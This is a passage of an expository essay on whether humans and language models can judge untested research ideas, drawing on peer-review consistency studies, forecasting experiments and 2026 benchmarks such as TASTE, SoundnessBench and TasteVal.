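A self-improvement loop that kept the version with the higher average would build these choices into every later version. After many rounds, the model might be excellent at coding and poor at medicine because of a decision about how to report multiple-choice results.

### The same limit for people

Arrow's theorem applies to any method that combines several rankings into one, whether a program, a committee or a single scientist carries it out. People can often avoid its limits because they know things the rankings leave out, such as how large a difference is or what a theory is for. A program with the same information could do the same. An argument that judgement goes beyond any rule therefore needs support from something other than the theorem.

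Kuhn's argument doesn't count against machine judgement either. Okasha notes that Kuhn wrote of "the algorithms of different individuals", and that Kuhn denied only that everyone had to share one algorithm. Two programs that weighted the standards differently would disagree, just as two chemists did over phlogiston. We should also expect some disagreement among expert reviewers, even when none of them has made a mistake.

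Kuhn saw an advantage in scientists weighing the standards differently. Adopting a new theory is risky, and their disagreement spreads the risk because the community pursues several theories at once. Developers could do something similar by running several improvement loops that give the standards different weights, though they would eventually have to choose among the results.

Some sets of weights are still better than others. *Epistemic Virtues and Epistemic Values* objects that calling the standards "values" wrongly suggests that scientists can choose them as they please. The Akaike criterion supports this objection, because statisticians have arguments for its particular balance between fit and simplicity. To compare the two versions of the model, a hospital could estimate how much harm each kind of medical error would cause and how much time better code would save. The benchmark scores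 contain neither figure, so the person or program setting the weights has to know something about hospitals.

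## How well do people judge untested ideas?

People are the obvious comparison for a machine that judges new ideas, because they are the clearest example of general understanding. "Research taste" often refers to skill at telling which untested ideas are worth pursuing, but the term covers several abilities, including agreeing with other experts about a proposal, predicting correctly whether the idea will work, and seeing that it matters before the rest of the field does.

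Someone can have one of these abilities without the others. Ten engineers might all predict that sorting program C will take twelve seconds on the test file. Nine might then vote to drop it because it is slow, against the one who realises that customers will soon have files too large for the older versions.

### Two committees, the same papers

Most of the evidence about agreement comes from peer review, in which experts decide which papers a journal or conference should publish. NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, has twice sent about a tenth of its submissions to two separate committees. Cortes and Lawrence (2021), who ran the first experiment in 2014, give these results in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*:

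| | Committee 2 accepted | Committee 2 rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Committee 1 accepted | 22 | 21 |
| Committee 1 rejected | 22 | 101 |

The committees disagreed about 43 of the 166 papers, or 26 per cent, but most of the papers they agreed on were ones they both rejected. One committee accepted 43 papers and the other 44, and only 22 papers were accepted by both, so a different committee would have replaced about half of the accepted papers.

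The conference repeated the experiment in 2021 with about five times as many papers. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports that the committees disagreed on 203 of 882 papers, or 23 per cent. If both had accepted papers at random at the same rate, they would have disagreed on 35 per cent. One committee turned down 50.6 per cent of the papers that the other accepted. Agreement was lowest on which papers deserved special presentations. One committee chose 29 and the other chose 25, but only three papers were on both lists.

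The disagreement falls to 16 per cent without the cases where a committee had marked its decision as borderline. Careless reviewing is unlikely to explain the rest, because even co-authors ranking their own joint papers disagreed with each other roughly a third of the time.

### What a kappa value means

Raw agreement can be misleading when most papers get the same verdict. Researchers therefore often report Cohen's kappa, which allows for the agreement that chance would produce:

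κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. In 2021 the NeurIPS committees agreed on 77 per cent of papers. Chance would have given 64.9 per cent, so kappa was 0.121/0.351, or about 0.34.

Individual reviewers usually agree less than that. Bornmann, Mutz and Daniel (2010), in *A Reliability-Generalization Study of Journal Peer Reviews*, combined 48 studies covering 19,443 manuscripts and found a mean kappa of 0.17. If two reviewers each recommended half of what they read, that kappa would mean they agreed 58.5 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance.

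*Substantial Agreement of Referee Recommendations at a General Medical Journal*, a study of a German journal, argues that kappa makes reviewers look less reliable than they are. For example, if two reviewers each approve 90 per cent of papers, they would agree on 82 per cent by chance alone. If they actually agree on 88 per cent, kappa is only 0.33, even though they rarely disagree.

Under either measure, reviewers can agree and still be wrong. Cortes and Lawrence point out that two committees could agree by accepting whichever papers had the most references. These studies also had reviewers judge finished papers, which should be easier than judging plans because the papers already report results.

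### Grant proposals and unusual combinations

For *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016) worked with the administrators of a real grant competition at an American medical school. The competition attracted 150 research proposals on hormone-related diseases. Each of 142 researchers scored about 15 of them from 1 to 10 for likely impact, without knowing who had written them. Because the proposals were assigned at random, the roughly 14 people who scored each one had very different knowledge of its topic. Differences between the proposals explained only 26 per cent of the variation in scores.

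Boudreau and colleagues measured how close an evaluator was to a topic by comparing the proposal's keywords with those of the evaluator's publications. For the same proposal, the most distant evaluators gave scores about 0.9 points higher than the closest ones. The researchers think specialists were harsher because they noticed more faults. They also think the specialists' rankings were more meaningful than averages over larger, less expert groups, particularly among the best proposals.

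A proposal's novelty was measured as the share of its keyword pairs that had never appeared together in the medical literature. A proposal with 12 keywords has 66 pairs, so six new pairs would give it a novelty of 9 per cent. At low levels of novelty, scores tended to rise with novelty. But the most novel fifth of proposals scored so low that a straight line fitted to all the data falls by 2.67 points from the least novel proposal to the most novel.

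This might mean that experts undervalue new ideas, the explanation Boudreau and colleagues favour. However, they could not assign novelty at random, as they had assigned evaluators, so they had to adjust for things like the author's publication record. Nobody knew how good the proposals were, either. A combination of keywords can be new because nobody has thought of it or because it is pointless, and the researchers acknowledge that the most novel proposals may have been worse on average. The study measures agreement and shows what raises or lowers scores, but it cannot show whether the low scores were mistakes.

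### The same ideas before and after the work

One way to test people's judgements of ideas is to carry the ideas out. A group at Stanford did this in two stages, using ideas for new ways to prompt language models. In the first stage, described in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (Si, Yang and Hashimoto, 2024), 49 researchers each wrote a proposal. A system based on the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote proposals on the same topics, and a language model then put all of them into the same style. 79 researchers wrote 298 reviews without knowing which proposals people had written.

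The reviewers rated the AI ideas 5.64 out of 10 for novelty on average, and the human ideas 4.84. The overall scores, 4.85 for the AI ideas and 4.68 for the human ones, were too close to show which group was better. The human ideas weren't the writers' best, since 37 of the 49 writers thought of theirs on the spot, and on average the writers ranked the ideas they submitted in the top 43 per cent of their past ideas.

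The reviewers also had trouble agreeing. Si and colleagues split them into two groups and checked whether both groups ranked the same ideas as best and worst. The groups agreed 56.1 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent expected by chance. On the same measure, reviewers of finished papers at NeurIPS 2021 agreed 66 per cent of the time. In Si and colleagues' study, an idea's overall score closely followed how exciting reviewers found it, and had almost no correlation with how feasible they thought it was.

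For the second stage, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, recruited 43 researchers and assigned each of them one idea at random from their preferred topics. They spent an average of 103 hours running the experiments and writing a short paper. Another 58 researchers reviewed the results, again without knowing where the ideas came from. These are the average scores before and after the work:

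| | Human ideas (19) | AI ideas (24) |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 → 4.90 | 5.78 → 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 → 4.48 | 5.65 → 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 → 4.78 | 6.00 → 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 → 3.97 | 5.38 → 3.41 |

The AI ideas first scored 0.79 points higher overall than the human ideas, then 0.56 points lower. With only 43 projects, the final deficit could be due to chance, but the AI ideas' scores fell significantly more than the human ideas' scores on all four measures.

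Before the ideas were carried out, reviewers often scored them on the assumption that they would succeed. Afterwards, reviewers could see, for example, that an elaborate AI-written method for making responses more empathetic did little better than a simple prompt asking for empathy. They also noticed missing comparisons and heavy computing requirements, which the earlier reviewers had mostly overlooked. The people who carried out the ideas changed some experimental details, such as replacing expensive human raters with a language model in six of the AI projects, but leaving out those six didn't change the result.

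Selection may also have contributed. The system generated 4,000 ideas on each topic, most of them near-duplicates, and a language model picked the most promising. That process favours ideas that look good before they are tested, and the human reviewers may have liked the same features.

Scores for individual ideas before and after the work were only weakly correlated in most cases. The human ideas kept nearly the same average on three of the four measures, but a stable average doesn't show that reviewers could tell which ideas would do well. Among the AI ideas, those rated more exciting beforehand tended to be rated less exciting afterwards. The first stage measured reviewers' opinions and how much they agreed, and the second tested how well those opinions predicted another panel's scores, which were themselves partly a matter of opinion.

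### Forecasting results

Some studies avoid that problem by asking experts to predict known results they haven't seen. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) took 45 pairs of competing methods from published papers on language models. They asked 25 researchers, five for each topic, which method in each pair had won on more benchmarks. The majority vote was right 48.9 per cent of the time, slightly worse than chance. Even the best forecaster on each topic, chosen in hindsight, reached only 60 per cent.

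The researchers agreed with their group's majority 75.1 per cent of the time. Five people voting by coin toss would agree with their own majority about 69 per cent of the time, because each person's vote counts towards the majority. Any shared opinions that raised agreement above this chance level did not help the researchers identify the better method. They may have shared a preference for mathematically complex methods, which they often wrongly chose over simpler ones.

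With 45 pairs, the experts' true accuracy could be several points higher or lower. The pairs were also chosen to be difficult, and the experts spent about nine minutes on each answer, far less than a researcher would spend before committing to a project.

Experts in other sciences also found prediction hard, but they could tell when they were likely to be right. In *SciPredict*, Sehwag, Lau and colleagues (2026) asked specialists to predict the outcomes of recent experiments in physics, biology and chemistry, and to rate how predictable each outcome was without doing the experiment. The specialists were right about 20 per cent of the time overall. Their accuracy was about 5 per cent on questions they considered impossible to predict and about 80 per cent on those they considered most predictable. Given the low overall average, at most about a fifth of the questions can have been in the most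 predictable group.

Knowing which predictions to trust is valuable even though it rarely produces an answer, because a laboratory can skip the experiments those predictions cover and spend its money on others.

People have done better on broader questions. In *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026), people received evidence about 100 advances in AI research and answered questions about what would prove feasible, how and when. They got 73 per cent of the yes-or-no questions right and 67 per cent of the multiple-choice ones. Many of the advances had already happened. The researchers told participants to skip any they recognised, but knowing roughly how the field had developed may still have helped.

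The questions differ too much for a single figure to describe how well people predict results. Predicting that a line of research will eventually succeed is probably easier than predicting which of two similar methods will score higher. People need the first kind of forecast to choose what to work on, but an improvement loop that compares small edits depends on the second.

### Importance that the field has not seen

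A method can work without being important. Cortes and Lawrence tested whether reviewers could recognise importance by counting the citations that the 2014 NeurIPS submissions had received after seven years. Among the 414 accepted papers, the correlation between reviewers' scores and citations was 0.05, which is indistinguishable from zero. Among the 680 rejected papers they could trace, it was 0.22. The most cited rejected paper had more citations than all but two of the accepted ones.

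They conclude that reviewers were good at spotting weak papers and poor at spotting strong ones. The second finding calls for caution, because the accepted papers had all scored fairly well and a correlation is harder to detect within a narrow range of scores. But reviewers' recommendations at the German medical journal also showed no association with citations.

The conference also asked reviewers whether each paper was different enough from the usual submissions to have a major impact. Of all the questions in these studies, this one comes closest to testing whether reviewers can recognise importance that is not yet apparent. Among accepted papers, the answers had a correlation of 0.16 with later citations. Reviewers' confidence in their own reviews had a higher correlation, 0.25, perhaps because clearly written papers are both easier to review and more likely to be cited.

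Even citations measure only the importance that a field eventually notices, and seven years may be too short, as the long wait for Kepler's revision of Copernicus suggests. Agreement between reviewers is a worse measure, because a reviewer who sees a paper's value before anyone else counts as unreliable. None of these studies identifies such reviewers or shows how common they are.

### Many judges over many years

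Science has made enormous progress despite all this. A natural explanation is that nobody has to judge an idea correctly at the first attempt, because other people will judge it later and experiments will show who was right.

Repeated attempts make up for a lot of random error. If a good paper has an even chance of acceptance at each conference, and the committees' errors are independent, it has a seven in eight chance of being accepted within three tries. Cortes and Lawrence traced rejected papers and found that 427 had appeared in other conferences or journals. They argue that it is better for committees to make different mistakes than the same ones, since otherwise the same kind of paper would fail everywhere.

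Averaging helps for the same reason. In the grant competition, scores still had a standard deviation of 1.7 points after the researchers allowed for differences between proposals and between evaluators. Averaging 14 evaluators' scores reduces this random variation to about 0.45 points. But if every evaluator takes two points off an unusual proposal, the average is also two points too low.

In *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences* (Gong, Li and Zhou, 2026), a majority vote of 48 management editors matched only 41.6 per cent of research pitches to the correct journal tier out of four. The paper argues that thousands of such noisy decisions over decades still produce a consistent ranking of research. Such a ranking shows what a field values, but it could also preserve the field's blind spots, because the same preferences shape each new decision.

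Experiments can correct a mistake that everyone shares, as they did for the AI-written ideas on prompting. An AI system could use the same arrangement even if it judged ideas no better than people do, as long as its evaluators made different mistakes and it could reliably learn the experiments' results.

But this correction is slow, and it happens only for ideas that somebody tries. The 43 prompting projects took about 4,400 hours of work in total. Boudreau and colleagues cite earlier research in which scientists abandoned between a third and a half of the projects that funders had rejected. If any of those rejections were mistakes, nobody may ever run the experiments that would show it.

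## How well do language models judge untested ideas?

A language model can read a research proposal in under a minute, so a laboratory could use one to screen thousands of ideas it will never have the staff to test. Even modest skill at picking the better ones would save a lot of work, since testing the 43 ideas about prompting took about 4,400 hours. Several groups measured this skill in 2026. Their results range from no better than chance to better than the experts, partly because the groups defined the right answer differently.

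### How researchers built TASTE

AI safety research tries to reduce risks from AI systems, including ones that don't exist yet, so often no experiment can show which of two projects was the better choice. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) therefore uses the preferences of experienced researchers as its standard.

The team began with 93 proposals that people had written for a four-month research fellowship at Anthropic. Claude Opus 4.6 worked out questions that might have motivated these proposals. The team added some questions of its own and kept 45 from the combined list. Opus 4.6 then wrote 80 proposals for each question, and several rounds of selection cut these to three per question, or 135 in all. One round favoured proposals that resembled the human ones, because the team had found that resemblance was a useful sign of quality.

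Ten safety researchers, with between six months and four years of experience, rated the proposals. For each question, four of them separately read the proposals, gave each one an overall score from 1 (a typical idea from a language model) to 5 (worthy of a full-time researcher), and recorded their confidence. Each then discussed disagreements with one partner and revised the scores.

The original scores were almost useless as a standard. When one researcher preferred one proposal to another, researchers other than their partner agreed only 53 per cent of the time. After the discussions, agreement was 68 per cent for preferences held with strong confidence, though that figure is based on only about 60 comparisons. Averaging the two partners' original scores did not produce the same gain, so the discussion itself seems to have helped.

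Baig and colleagues used a model to sort 129 of the disagreements by cause. In 17 per cent of them, one researcher had misread the proposal, a mistake that a short conversation can fix. In 23 per cent, the researchers expected different experimental results. In 21 per cent, they weighed importance, novelty and feasibility differently, just as Kuhn's chemists weighed their standards differently.

To get clearer labels, the team also compared proposals written for different questions. It kept a pair only if the same researcher had scored the two proposals at least two points apart and had strong confidence in both scores. This left 166 pairs, but one proposal appeared in 40 of them. After the team limited each proposal to ten appearances, 92 pairs remained. Each label is one researcher's preference, and a single researcher supplied 38 of the 92.

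Baig and colleagues estimated how well people would do by taking a score for each proposal in a pair from researchers who had not discussed it with the person behind the label. The higher score matched the label 77 per cent of the time. But the two scores could come from different people, and some people mark more generously than others. On the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals, the higher score matched the label 83 per cent of the time.

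### Nineteen models and a coin

The team gave the 92 pairs to 19 models released between October 2025 and July 2026. Fable 5, an Anthropic model from June 2026, scored highest, at 60 per cent. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, from February, scored lowest, at 41 per cent. Each score has an error bar of about ten points either way, so nearly all of them could be the result of guessing.

Luck may explain some of Fable 5's lead too. If 19 people judged every pair by tossing a coin, we would expect the best to get about 60 per cent right and the worst about 40. The models' average was 52 per cent.

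The 74 pairs that combine proposals from different questions give better evidence of real ability. Fable 5 got 69 per cent of these right when it could see the questions and 61 per cent when it couldn't. The 69 per cent is more than three standard errors above chance, but the evidence is weaker than that suggests because the same proposals appear in several pairs.

On the 18 pairs where both proposals answered the same question, Fable 5 scored only 31 per cent with the question visible. People and models were both instructed not to focus on how well a proposal answered its question. The models focused on this anyway, and hiding the question raised the average score of five leading models on these pairs by 17 points. Part of their poor performance therefore came from attending to the question, which a developer could probably train a model not to do without improving its knowledge of research.

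Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, both from July 2026, scored near chance on TASTE, even though Baig and colleagues note that they were among the best models on general tests of AI agents. Doing well on those tests doesn't seem to guarantee this kind of judgement.

### Ten minutes per proposal

One objection to TASTE is that neither the people nor the models had much chance to think. The researchers had 90 minutes to read and score 15 proposals, then an hour to discuss them, or about ten minutes per proposal in total. Researchers would want longer than that before committing four months to a project. The models mostly used between a few hundred and a few thousand tokens (words or parts of words) per answer, and couldn't look up earlier work.

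The comparison was also uneven, because the people behind the 77 per cent figure had discussed their scores with a partner, while each model answered alone. Before those discussions, the people barely agreed with one another. Letting several models debate a proposal might be fairer, although a model that reasons before answering can already use extra effort to question its first impression. Fable 5 appeared to benefit from this, scoring 48 per cent at its lowest effort setting and 60 per cent at its highest, but no other model that Baig and colleagues tested improved consistently with effort.

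The wording of the prompt mattered about as much as the choice of model. These are the percentages of pairs that four models got right with different amounts of guidance. The examples were other proposals, with the researchers' scores and comments.

| | No guidance | Researchers' instructions | Instructions and examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 46 | 60 | 59 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 46 | 51 | 41 |
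| GPT-5.6 Sol | 46 | 48 | 54 |
| Kimi K3 | 58 | 59 | 66 |

When given the examples, models often resorted to crude rules, such as checking which techniques a particular researcher tended to like. In all these versions, the model had to predict one researcher's verdict. When Baig and colleagues asked for the model's own opinion instead, Opus 5's score rose from 51 to 62 per cent, slightly above Fable 5's. With 92 pairs, some of these differences are noise, but they still make it unsafe to assume that models of mid-2026 could score no higher than 60 per cent.

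### Approving too much or too little

A model that can't rank good ideas might still be useful if it could reject bad ones. In *SoundnessBench*, Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this on machine-learning proposals. They started with 35,209 papers submitted between 2022 and 2026 to ICLR, a leading conference, and kept those whose reviewers largely agreed about the soundness of the methods. A language model turned each paper into a proposal by extracting the hypothesis and planned experiments and leaving out the results. Dropping the papers with middling scores left 641 sound proposals and 458 unsound ones.

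Twelve models, the newest from early 2026, then judged whether each experimental plan could properly test its hypothesis. A stricter version of the prompt told them to call a proposal unsound unless it was clearly strong.

| | Unsound rejected, standard prompt | Sound approved, standard prompt | Unsound rejected, strict prompt | Sound approved, strict prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.0% | 99.4% | 39.3% | 76.1% |
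| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 26.0% | 96.1% | 89.1% | 35.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 28.2% | 97.2% | 72.2% | 66.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 64.6% | 74.6% | 100.0% | 0.0% |
| Average of all 12 | 26.0% | 91.8% | 80.1% | 36.2% |

With the standard prompt, the models approved 74 per cent of the unsound proposals on average. The strict prompt reduced this to 19.9 per cent, but the models also rejected most of the sound proposals, and GPT-5.4 rejected every proposal.

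On average, the strict prompt made the models reject more proposals without helping them tell sound ones from unsound ones. Suppose a model sees one of each and picks the one it approves, or picks at random if it gives both the same verdict. Its chance of picking the sound one is the average of the two percentages in the table. That is (26.0 + 91.8)/2, or about 59 per cent, for the standard prompt and about 58 per cent for the strict one. Opus 4.6 was an exception, rising from about 63 per cent to 69 with the strict prompt.

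If a laboratory had 100 proposals, of which 58 were sound, roughly the proportion in the benchmark, an average model with the standard prompt would pass 84 of them. Of those, 63 per cent would be sound, so the screening would achieve very little. With the strict prompt, the model would pass 29, of which 72 per cent would be sound, but it would reject 37 of the 58 sound ones. A laboratory that could generate proposals with very little effort might accept that loss. The loss would not be worth accepting if the rejected proposals included the most original ones, and the benchmark can't show whether they did.

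Since the ICLR reviewers had seen complete papers, they may have marked some down for faults that no reader of the proposal could detect. Ho and colleagues therefore had 12 machine-learning researchers judge 327 of the proposals without the results, one researcher per proposal. The models still approved an average of 64.8 per cent of those the researchers considered unsound. Missing information may account for some of the models' leniency, but most of it remained in this comparison.

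### Recognising what is new

A sound experiment can repeat what is already known, so a judge of novel improvements must also recognise novelty. Ho and colleagues list a separate benchmark for this, RINoBench. The model receives an idea and related work and judges how novel the idea is, and its judgements are compared with experts' labels. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) cites research by Sinhahajari and colleagues in which model judges disagreed with experts about novelty.

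The problem persists in more recent models. thezvi's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* quotes Anthropic's report on an exercise in which teams worked on demanding biology problems with Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026. Anthropic found the model highly capable at reviewing literature and analysing data, but poorly calibrated about novelty, as it overestimated how new a minor variation on existing work was.

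On TASTE, some models seemed to make useful judgments about novelty but not apply them when choosing the better proposal. Baig and colleagues asked five models separately which proposal in each pair was more novel and which was more important. The novelty answers correlated with the researchers' preferences at 0.36 to 0.51, and the importance answers at only 0.07 to 0.23. But when the same models chose the better proposal, their choices mostly followed their answers on importance and hardly reflected their answers on novelty.

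If that pattern holds for new proposals, a model might agree with the researchers more often by choosing whichever proposal it considers more novel. This wouldn't contradict Anthropic's finding about Mythos 5.2, because a judge can overrate the novelty of every idea and still correctly tell which of two is more novel.

### What a field does next

Choosing which ideas to propose is also a form of judgement. Zhong and colleagues collected the literature of four fields up to the end of 2025 and had six models search it and write more than 90,000 proposals in total. They then compared the proposals with papers that researchers in those fields published between January and August 2026. Two of the fields, machine-learning systems and code generation, were well established, while research on world models and on automating research was still emerging.

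For the comparison, a language model divided each idea into five parts: the type of contribution, the problem, the motivation, the approach and the research plan. A part of a human paper counted as matched if at least one of the five most similar proposals agreed with it. Rarer agreements counted for more. Each part had weight −log<sub>2</sub> *p*, where *p* is the proportion of human papers that shared that part with a similar paper. For example, the type of contribution would have weight 1 if half of the papers shared it with a similar paper, and the research plan would have weight 6 if one in 64 did.

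By this measure, the human papers from 2026 matched one another on 10.5 to 13.9 per cent of their weighted content, depending on the field. Even researchers in the same field rarely pursue the same approach. The models' proposals reached about 18 per cent of this human level on average, and 26 per cent for choosing the same earlier literature to cite. They matched human papers much more often on problems and motivations than on approaches and plans. Making the set of proposals up to 17 times larger still left them well below the human level.

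A proposal that nobody in the field pursued could be a missed opportunity, and the score would then penalise models for spotting what a judge of novel improvements should notice. To check this, Zhong and colleagues had experts review proposals and papers without knowing which were which. The AI proposals trailed furthest behind the papers on expected success, and those that matched no human paper got the worst ratings. This is some evidence that the unmatched ideas were weaker, but it isn't conclusive, because such ratings predict results poorly and experts tend to mark down the most unusual ideas.

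The human papers also have an advantage because their authors had tried the approaches and could abandon or change the ones that failed before publishing, whereas the models had to specify an approach before anybody had tested it. Some of the gap in approaches and plans may therefore reflect what people learned during the work rather than their judgement at the start.

Baig and colleagues report a small, more direct trial. In December 2025 they chose the two best of 40 model-written proposals and entered them in a real selection meeting for the Anthropic fellowship. Nobody noticed that a model had written them. One came 37th out of 74 and the other came last.

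### Choosing the next step

Models do better on smaller decisions. Anthropic compared the next steps that models proposed with those that people had chosen at 129 points in past investigations. The November 2025 models proposed a better step than the person 51 per cent of the time, and the April 2026 models did so 64 per cent of the time.

These figures don't show that the newer models usually choose better than people, because Anthropic selected moments when the person had made a mistake. Suppose two equally good researchers each choose badly three times in ten, independently of each other. If we look only at the occasions when the first chose badly, the second will have done better in 70 per cent of them. But people may make more mistakes at difficult moments, which would make the comparison harder for the models too.

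This selection can't easily explain the rise from 51 to 64 per cent, since it affected both figures. Chance might account for some of the rise, because each figure has a margin of error of eight or nine points. The judge was also a Claude model, so it may be biased towards the kind of step that Claude proposes, and that bias could be stronger for newer versions that reason more like the judge.

*TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) avoided both problems by judging ideas on the results of experiments. Each of the benchmark's eight tasks gives a model an open-ended AI research problem. The model designs an experiment, a separate AI agent writes the code and reports the result, and the model uses that result to design the next experiment. The coding agent is the same in every run, so differences in programming skill don't affect the comparison. A run stops after 120 hours, or when its experiments have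 used 40 hours on an H100, a powerful AI chip.

The benchmark defines taste as efficiency, so a model that matches an expert's score with half as much computing for its experiments has twice the expert's taste. Sherburn recruited 24 experts and used the best attempt on each task as the standard. Claude Opus 5.5, the best of 20 models, was 2.3 times as efficient as that standard. The confidence interval runs from 1.15 to 4.37, so the model was probably better than the experts, but how much better is uncertain.

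The multiplier of the leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. But the final scores have not accelerated in the same way. This could be because late experiments usually add little. If an expert spends the second half of the budget improving a score from 80 to 82, a model that reaches 82 halfway through has a multiplier of two, although it was only two points ahead then.

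### Why the results disagree

TasteVal can reward a choice that surprised every expert, if the experiment works. TASTE cannot do this, because a model would lose the point for favouring a proposal whose value the researcher had missed. IdeaTaste has a similar limitation, since its matching score credits only ideas that people published.

Labels based on opinion also contain mistakes, but these don't explain the models' low scores on TASTE, and correcting for them closes little of the gap between models and people. Suppose one proposal in each pair is truly better, and the label and the other researchers' preference each independently identify it with probability *q*. They then agree with probability *q*² + (1 − *q*)². An agreement rate of 77 per cent implies a *q* of about 0.87, so even a perfect judge would match only about 87 per cent of the labels. On the same assumptions, a model that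 matches 60 per cent of the labels picks the better proposal about 64 per cent of the time.

The size of the decision probably matters more. Someone choosing a whole project has to predict how months of work will go and how much the answer will matter, whereas someone choosing the next experiment already has the results of earlier ones and wastes one experiment if the choice is bad. Sherburn counts picking interesting problems as part of research taste but leaves it out of TasteVal, where the problem is fixed and each task has a score. The benchmark therefore tests judgement within a search, like that of a prover choosing which lemma to try.

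The trends differ in the same way. TasteVal shows progress since late 2025, as does Anthropic's comparison, which runs to April 2026. On TASTE, successive versions of Claude Opus released between November 2025 and July 2026 scored 54, 45, 49, 55 and 51 per cent, with no clear improvement. In IdeaTaste, models trained before 2026 matched more human ideas than later models. However, that study included lightweight models such as Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, so it is weak evidence about the best systems of late 2026.

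SoundnessBench's results are mixed and depend on the prompt. By the earlier calculation, OpenAI's GPT-4o would pick the sound proposal from a pair 52 per cent of the time with the standard prompt, and the newer GPT-5.4 would do so 70 per cent of the time. With the strict prompt, GPT-4o would be right 56 per cent of the time, but GPT-5.4 rejected every proposal, so it could only guess and would be right 50 per cent of the time.

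## Can judgement be learned from records of past decisions and outcomes?

Most of the models in those tests had no special training in judging research. The testers described the task in a prompt and relied on what the models had already learned. A developer could instead train a model on thousands of past cases to learn what the successful ones had in common.

Suppose the sorting company has records of 5,000 pairs of program versions, and knows which version in each pair customers were still using a year later. It can train a judge on these records even if nobody knows why customers preferred one version to the other. The judge takes descriptions of both versions and outputs a probability *p* that the first did better. If the first did do better, the judge's error is −ln *p*, which is 0.69 when *p* is 0.5 and 0.11 when *p* is 0.9. A training algorithm adjusts the judge's parameters to reduce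 the average error, and the company then tests the judge on pairs left out of training. People supply the labels (here, which version lasted) without writing down a standard for what makes a version better.

The label determines what the judge learns to predict. Researchers have used as labels citations, the journal that published a paper, and the results of experiments.

### Citations

Tong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, built 720,341 pairs of papers from the same field and period, in which one paper had many more citations than the other. They trained language models to pick the more cited paper from the titles and abstracts. For each pair, the model wrote several answers with its reasoning, and each answer scored 1 if right and 0 if wrong. Training then made answers that scored above the group's average more likely and those below it less likely.

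These are the scores of the best judge, which has 30 billion parameters:

| Test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Citations, papers up to 2024 | 69.7% | 82.7% |
| Citations, papers from 2025 | 71.7% | 83.1% |
| Reviewers' scores at ICLR | 76.8% | 88.5% |

An answer counted as correct only if the model picked the right paper in both orders. A judge that guessed at random each time would score 25 per cent, and one that guessed once and kept its answer would score 50 per cent. GPT-5.4, a much stronger general model, scored 81.6 per cent on the first test without this training, so the training may mainly have brought a small model up to the level of a large one.

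The judge seems to have learned more than which authors and topics are popular. When Tong and colleagues compared papers linked to the same computer scientist, or papers on similar topics, training still improved accuracy by 8 to 12 points. A version trained only on computer science improved in physics from 64.4 to 70.9 per cent, so some of what attracts citations is common to different fields. But much of it may be particular to each field, since training on all fields raised the physics score to 81.2 per cent.

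*TastyBench* found that models not trained for the task did poorly on a harder version of it. It ranked 38 papers on reinforcement learning for language models by citation velocity, the rate at which they gained citations over their first 15 months. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 compared summaries of the papers in pairs, and all predicted the ranking about equally badly, even when the prompt told them to care only about citations. This version was harder because all 38 papers had at least 20 citations and covered one narrow subject, whereas Tong and colleagues had chosen pairs with a large gap in citations.

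TastyBench questions its own measure, citation velocity, which may reflect famous authors or access to computing power. Its set of published successes cannot show whether a model recognises ideas that will fail, and it had no human scores for comparison. *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) adds that citations arrive years after the decision a judge is supposed to help with.

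### Publication venue

A journal's decision to accept a paper comes much sooner. Gong and colleagues had experts sort the journals of eight social sciences into four tiers. They reduced each article to a short pitch giving its research question and theory, without the methods, results, authors or journal. They then trained models to predict the tier from about 2,100 to 5,600 pitches per field, and tested them on articles published after June 2025. The best model's accuracy ranged from 55.0 per cent in public administration to 85.5 per cent in psychology.

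Management was the only field in which people took the same test:

| Judge | Pitches placed in the right tier |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 25% |
| Average of 11 frontier models | 31.1% |
| Best of those models | 38.8% |
| Model trained to reason before answering | 40.3% |
| Majority vote, 174 junior researchers | 40.8% |
| Majority vote, 48 editors and board members | 41.6% |
| Best model trained directly on the labels | 59.2% |

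The comparison slightly favours the trained model. Each editor or board member rated eight of the 120 pitches, so typically only about three people voted on a pitch, and the 41.6 per cent excludes 31 pitches on which they tied.

The trained models had also been given thousands of examples of where the field sets the boundaries between tiers. The 11 frontier models had not, and six of them never put a pitch in the lowest tier. When Gong and colleagues instead asked which of two pitches came from the better journal, a trained version of GPT-4.1 was right 84.3 per cent of the time, compared with 76.0 per cent for the same model before training and 78.7 per cent for GPT-5.2. This suggests that the untrained models could already rank pitches fairly well, and that much of what they lacked was information about the boundaries between tiers.

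The trained models were also more accurate when they were more confident. They averaged 94.6 per cent accuracy across the eight fields on the tenth of pitches where their confidence was highest. Gong and colleagues therefore recommend using them to sort the clear cases and leaving the rest to people.

### Why reasoning did not help

Training a model to reason before it answers has produced large gains in mathematics and programming, but in management it did worse than training on the labels alone. Gong and colleagues suggest that editors apply a standard they cannot put into words, so a model that has to reason its way to a judgement loses part of what it has learned. When the model's reasoning and final answer disagreed, accuracy fell sharply.

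Another possible reason is that direct training gives the model more information. It shows the model the correct tier for every pitch, whereas reinforcement learning shows only whether the tier it chose was correct, so a wrong answer still leaves three possibilities. A model that starts near chance is also unlikely to produce much sound reasoning to reinforce. The citation judge started at about 70 per cent and improved through trained reasoning, though Tong and colleagues did not report a version trained directly on the labels for comparison.

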